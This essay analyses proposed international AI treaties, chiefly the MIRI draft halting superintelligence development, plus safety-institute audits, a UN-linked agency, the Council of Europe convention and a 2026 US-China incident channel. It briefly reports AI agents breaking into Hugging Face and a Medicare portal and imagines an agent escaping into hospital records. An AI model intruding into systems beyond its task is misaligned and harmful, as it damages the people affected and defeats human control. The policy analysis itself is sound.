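Researchers and campaigners have drafted AI treaties in some detail, but no government appears to have adopted one as its negotiating position. Most of the drafts would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, whose thresholds range from 10²¹ operations, in a treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, which the campaign group PauseAI prefers. By common estimates, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The lowest threshold would therefore cover systems that hardly anyone considers dangerous, and the highest would exclude any model much smaller than GPT-4.

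Negotiators could probably compromise on a number, but they would find it harder to agree on who may change it later, who can refuse an inspection and what happens to a state that cheats.

### An executive council of two

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of more capable AI everywhere, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing systems.

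Under Article III, a technical body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. An executive council would supervise it, appoint its director-general, set the budget and approve inspections of suspected sites. The council's initial members would be the United States and China.

Either country can block the council's "proactive" decisions, which all need consensus, and can also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, such as a new method making small training runs dangerous, the director-general can change a limit immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and the article leaves unclear whether a member could veto it sooner.

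Scher and colleagues say that their council emulates the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but no country has a veto on that board. The MIRI draft keeps the great-power veto and moves it to a smaller body. France, Russia and the United Kingdom would lose their vetoes, so a quarrel over Ukraine could no longer end the inspection of data centres. But China and the United States would have a broader veto than they have in the Security Council, because it would also cover the technical body's everyday decisions.

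The council can also admit new members, each of which would get a veto under the consensus rule. If France, Russia and the United Kingdom joined, any of the five permanent members could again block a decision.

All this is defensible because the agreement is meant to stop two particular countries from racing each other, and votes from other states cannot replace the consent of either. China would probably not join a treaty that let twenty smaller countries outvote it on Chinese data centres.

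### Who may train what

The draft treaty would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations. Some developers had already passed that limit before the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for improvements in training methods.

A developer would need permission for any run using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, while smaller runs would need no approval. To get permission, it would have to show the technical body its code and data and obtain written approval from both Chinese and American inspectors at the site. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an Indian university's project, and an American inspector could stop a Chinese one.

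By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained above the limit, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft doesn't try to recall these models, but it limits further training of any such model to 10²³ operations.

### Counting chips

A limit on operations is useful only if inspectors can find the computers. The draft therefore requires declared facilities to house every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to list the chips and their locations, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors would have to witness the destruction of broken ones.

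The figure of 16 is based on an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that speed they would need almost two years for 10²⁴, so a developer with one small hidden cluster would make slow progress. A hundred such clusters working together could finish in about a week, so the draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if a network lets them share the work.

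A few companies make almost all advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find, and governments would have to combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblower reports. Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary declaration because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing, since a data centre that runs existing models for customers contains much the same equipment as one that trains new models. The draft relies at first on people with continuing access to the buildings, and would later use tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which engineers still have to develop.

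In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described one way to verify how an AI model was trained. Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would later give inspectors a full account of its training run, and they would repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether the results matched the records. Both governments would have to trust the chips' firmware and the computer used for the checks.

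### Whether AI is too hard to inspect

Critics of the comparison with nuclear treaties point out that a better training method, unlike uranium, is an idea that anyone can copy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that supports this point, in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, few enough that nobody would need permission to train it under the draft's present limits.

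To address this, the draft would restrict research into more efficient methods and better AI chips, as well as training. Verification would involve interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of. Whistleblowers would have a right to asylum, and their employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them.

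This is the weakest part of the verification plan. Governments could probably detect a secret project with thousands of chips and hundreds of staff, but not five people testing a new method on ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues more or less concede. Chip monitoring is best seen as a way to gain some years, and it would gain fewer the longer governments waited to start, because more chips would already be in unknown hands. The weakness would matter much less for a treaty that only required safety tests of the largest models, since leading AI companies have strong commercial reasons to use as many chips as they can get.

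### Inspections and disputes

Under Article X, any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the executive council must approve it by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The inspected country also has to accept the inspectors, and it need not allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

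Besides relying on these inspections, each of the two powers would use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Each could also draw conclusions from a refused inspection. For example, if satellite images showed that a Chinese site was using far more electricity than declared, and China then blocked a visit, the American government might reasonably conclude that the agreement had failed. Smaller countries would not have this information unless one of the two powers chose to share it.

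Under Article XI, a party with a complaint notifies the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaint goes to the executive council. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the "protective actions" in Article XII.

Neither Article III nor Article XI stops an accused council member from voting. The draft does not define "proactive decision". If the term covers a finding of violation, the United States and China, the two states most able to build superintelligence, could each block a finding against itself, while the rules could still be enforced against every other state.

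Article XI gives the World Court no role. Scher and colleagues mention the Court only in their commentary, where they note that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages parties to refer disputes to it. They also suggest that their council's recommendations could go to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as grave chemical weapons cases do. None of this gives the Court jurisdiction. If Indian researchers thought the technical body had wrongly banned their work, India would have to appeal to the two governments that controlled that body.

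### Protective actions and the risk of war

Article XII lets a single party act without the executive council's approval. If the party has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may sabotage the project's computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, even in a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop once the danger is over. The executive council reviews the action afterwards.

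Combined with the draft's voting rules, this makes it procedurally easier to attack a data centre than to inspect it. China could veto an inspection of its own data centre but not an American attack on it. In the review that followed, the United States might be able to block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but training an AI model is not an attack, and the harm might be years away or never happen. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. A new treaty could not widen the right of self-defence, because the Charter prevails over other treaties and states outside the agreement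 would not have consented to it.

Scher and colleagues cite later cases, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force against a technology they fear, but not that international law permits it. The 2025 strikes also damaged verification, because they led the IAEA to withdraw its inspectors from Iran.

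The more serious objection is that attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. Under Article XII, parties promise not to retaliate against a "measured" protective action or treat it as a provocation. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep that promise while missiles are landing on its territory, or to know in the first hour how limited the attack will be.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger of superintelligence would be willing to use force anyway, so it is safer to state the conditions openly. That is a fair argument for clear warnings, and it carries some weight when the target is a small state or a criminal group. Between the two council members, China and the United States, the credible penalty is that the injured side drops its own restraint, which is how the nuclear treaties ended. Drafters could remove military action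 from Article XII with little loss of deterrence between the two, and other governments would find the treaty much easier to sign.

### Two governments deciding for everyone

Other governments could object to China and the United States deciding which computers the rest of the world may own. Scher and colleagues expect that the two could attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI, and by imposing sanctions on some of those that refused. States that stayed out would be denied large quantities of AI chips, so the choice to join would not be entirely free. The council could invite selected countries to its debates but would not have to give them a vote.

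Part of the reply is practical, since fewer parties can change the rules faster and most countries have no frontier developers to restrain. Every country would also be safer if the two leading ones stopped racing, provided that Scher and colleagues are right about the danger.

But a government can welcome the result and still object to having no say. A compromise would still require China and the United States to consent to any change in the limits, but would also require approval by a majority of the members elected by the other parties. Those parties could refuse rules that burdened only them, though they still could not impose anything on the two powers. For inspections, the council could adopt the chemical weapons rule unchanged.

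### A treaty run by safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder agreement, a "conditional AI safety treaty". Above a computing threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits. The network could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable, but the treaty would not impose a general halt.

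This approach uses existing organisations instead of creating a new council. When Scholefield and colleagues were writing, in early 2025, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore and the United States had institutes or similar bodies. Their list includes none in China, which would have to take part for the treaty to cover frontier AI.

The great powers could still end up with a veto. If each institute had authority only in its own country, the American government could tell its institute not to pause an American company. If the network could overrule a national institute, China and the United States would presumably demand the right to block such decisions, as they would in any other international body.

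The tests are also uncertain. Britain's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in a test's wording can alter the result. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help.

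Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that their models are safe. Who bears the burden of proof might decide an international dispute. A government could defend almost any training run if the institutes had to prove danger, but hardly any frontier run could go ahead if companies had to prove safety with current methods.

### An agency linked to the UN

Many people's first idea is an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The heads of OpenAI suggested something like it for superintelligence in May 2023, and Norway and Finland returned to the comparison in September 2026. A UN advisory body considered the idea in 2024 but did not recommend creating an agency yet. It said governments might need one with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

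How governments created the agency would largely determine what it could do:

- The General Assembly could set it up by majority vote. No state could veto this, but the agency could enter only countries that let it in.
- States could found it by treaty and then link it to the UN, as they did with the IAEA. It could inspect the parties, but China and the United States could stay out.
- The Security Council could create it under Chapter VII, as it created a commission to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It could demand entry anywhere, but any permanent member could veto it, and Iraq had just lost a war.

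A treaty-based agency is the most plausible of the three. Its statute could send legal disputes to the World Court, as the IAEA's does, but like the IAEA it would depend on the Security Council for compulsory sanctions.

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In late 2025 Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders as a body that could set rules and make AI a public good for all countries, according to the Greek article *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»* from Liberal.gr. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. It could help poorer countries, but sharing technology and agreeing on general rules would not require China to open its laboratories. The American government would also be very unlikely to accept inspectors from a body based in Shanghai.

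### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already signed one general treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. China and Russia took no part in the negotiations.

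The parties promise that the use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to challenge serious harm. They can choose how to apply these duties to private companies. The text does not limit computing power or specifically address loss of control.

The convention exempts most of what would matter in a dispute between great powers. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover an experimental agent that escaped and broke into hospital records, but the government that hosted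 the developer could still invoke the national security exemption.

The parties to the convention report to a conference of their own representatives. There are no inspectors, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave on three months' notice. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and apparently none had done so a year after the signing ceremony.

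China could join the convention only if every existing party agreed to invite it. The convention was not designed to stop a dangerous training run, but it may still improve how European police forces and welfare offices use AI.

### Inside or outside the UN

| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | UN-linked agency, founded by treaty | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | China and the United States, by consensus | National safety institutes | An elected board, by majority | A conference of the parties |
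| Who can block | Either of the two | The host government, unless the network can overrule it | No single state on the board, but any permanent member in the Security Council | The government concerned, in practice |
| How breaches come to light | Chip registers, inspectors, national intelligence | Audits of developers | Declarations and inspections | Governments' own reports |
| Who judges a dispute | The executive council | The institutes | The board, or the World Court if the statute allows it | The parties, by negotiation |
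| Who enforces | The council, and individual states by sanctions, sabotage or force | Institutes with the power to pause development | The board by withdrawing benefits, the Security Council by sanctions | Each party, at home |

The MIRI draft stays outside the UN, so two governments could bring it into effect without waiting for 191 others, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom could not veto it. But it would have no legal hold over states that refuse to join, and its appeal to Article 51 does not make up for that. A UN-linked agency's findings would be harder to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda, but its members might spend years agreeing on its powers.

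Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a problem for every proposed treaty. It has no seat in the UN, and China would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

China and the United States could also agree outside the UN and then ask the Security Council to make parts of the deal binding on everyone, as the Council did with the Iran nuclear agreement in 2015. Their joint sponsorship would remove the two main obstacles to the resolution. France, Russia and the United Kingdom could each still veto it, and might ask for seats on the executive council in return for their votes. Granting the seats might be worthwhile if it secured a duty on all UN members to control chips, as long as the new seats carried no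 veto over inspections.

### Companies and the states that host them

All of these designs assume that governments control AI. Chesterman disputes this in *Silicon Sovereigns*, arguing that debate has focused too much on rivalry between countries and too little on the imbalance between public authorities and private companies. A handful of firms own the models and the computers, and in his view their influence now rivals that of states. If he is right, a treaty that only governments sign might bind the wrong parties.

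He is right that the companies have the knowledge. Australia, for instance, learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI. A government that relies on a company to explain what its models can do is badly placed to assure other governments that the company is obeying a treaty.

Companies are still vulnerable to governments in other ways, because they need land, electricity, chips and export licences. On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department restricted the remote use of certain advanced chips. Four days later Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he did this, more of the world's computing power would come under one government and be easier to count.

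So the American government can restrain its companies, but it may not want to, because it wants them to win. Drafters could respond to Chesterman's point by putting duties on developers as well as states. For instance, treaty inspectors might deal directly with a company's engineers, and national law could make executives personally liable for false declarations.

### The US–China incident channel

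The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile agreed to something far smaller, a channel for AI incidents and talks on the technology. They reached the agreement at a summit in Washington in late September 2026, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House account of a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange promised by November. China published almost the same wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but used the term AI where the White House used Trump's preferred "super intelligence".

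Neither government's wording defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated that the dialogue might cover testing advanced models before release, preserving human control and reporting serious incidents directly, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). He did not say whether the channel was working yet.

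Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

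Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details (KJZZ). The same day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

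The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in writing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons but commits the two governments to less. An army could also let a drone choose its own targets and still comply, if a general had ordered the wider operation.

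It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the exchange promised for November. If it was, AI was one of several topics in an hour-long meeting that also covered Iran, Taiwan and farm exports. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

A working channel would still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message could stop China from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the other government may not answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The governments could reduce the risk of an unanswered call by naming the technical staff on each side, testing the line every month and agreeing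 on a list of events that each must report within a day.

Trump's "two of us" and the MIRI draft both leave the rules to the same two governments, but nothing yet suggests that Trump has inspectors or limits on training in mind.

### The case against any global regime

On the day he met Xi, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. In September he had also given a strategic reason, saying that the United States led China by at least a year and was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News.

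A leader has more to lose from a freeze than a follower, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, which they put at only about six months in 2025. A shorter lead means the United States would sacrifice less, but it might also have a greater fear that China would cheat and overtake it.

Bessent also argued that the American lead was the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models, The Straits Times reports. Better American models may well help defend American networks, but they are less help against accidents, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were American.

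Some researchers oppose strict international control for different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually and that governments should focus on making institutions resilient. They think that limiting who may have powerful AI would concentrate it in a few hands and leave everyone else less prepared. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than defending against them.

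Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about ordinary cyberattacks, because companies can repair software once someone finds the flaw. Their view is less reassuring about a system that nobody can stop, though they doubt such a system is close. The incidents of 2026 justify faster reporting and outside tests, but they fall far short of proving that the world needs a halt lasting decades.

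Poorer countries have a further reason to be suspicious, because a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would let American companies keep selling the models they had already built but stop Brazil or Kenya from ever training an equivalent. According to The Daily Jagran, Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and has offered developing countries open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Sharing models this way would be hard to combine with the monitoring in the MIRI draft.

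Civil liberties would also be at risk if an authority knew the location of every large group of chips, interviewed scientists and banned some of their research, because governments could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that superintelligence would otherwise end up in the hands of perhaps ten people or fewer. That argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger. These sceptics have less reason to object to a treaty that only requires audits of the largest developers.

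Opponents in democracies also doubt that both sides would comply equally. An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could report it to a newspaper or to Congress, while a Chinese engineer who reported one might be imprisoned. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, but a Chinese engineer would first have to get the evidence and their family out of the country.
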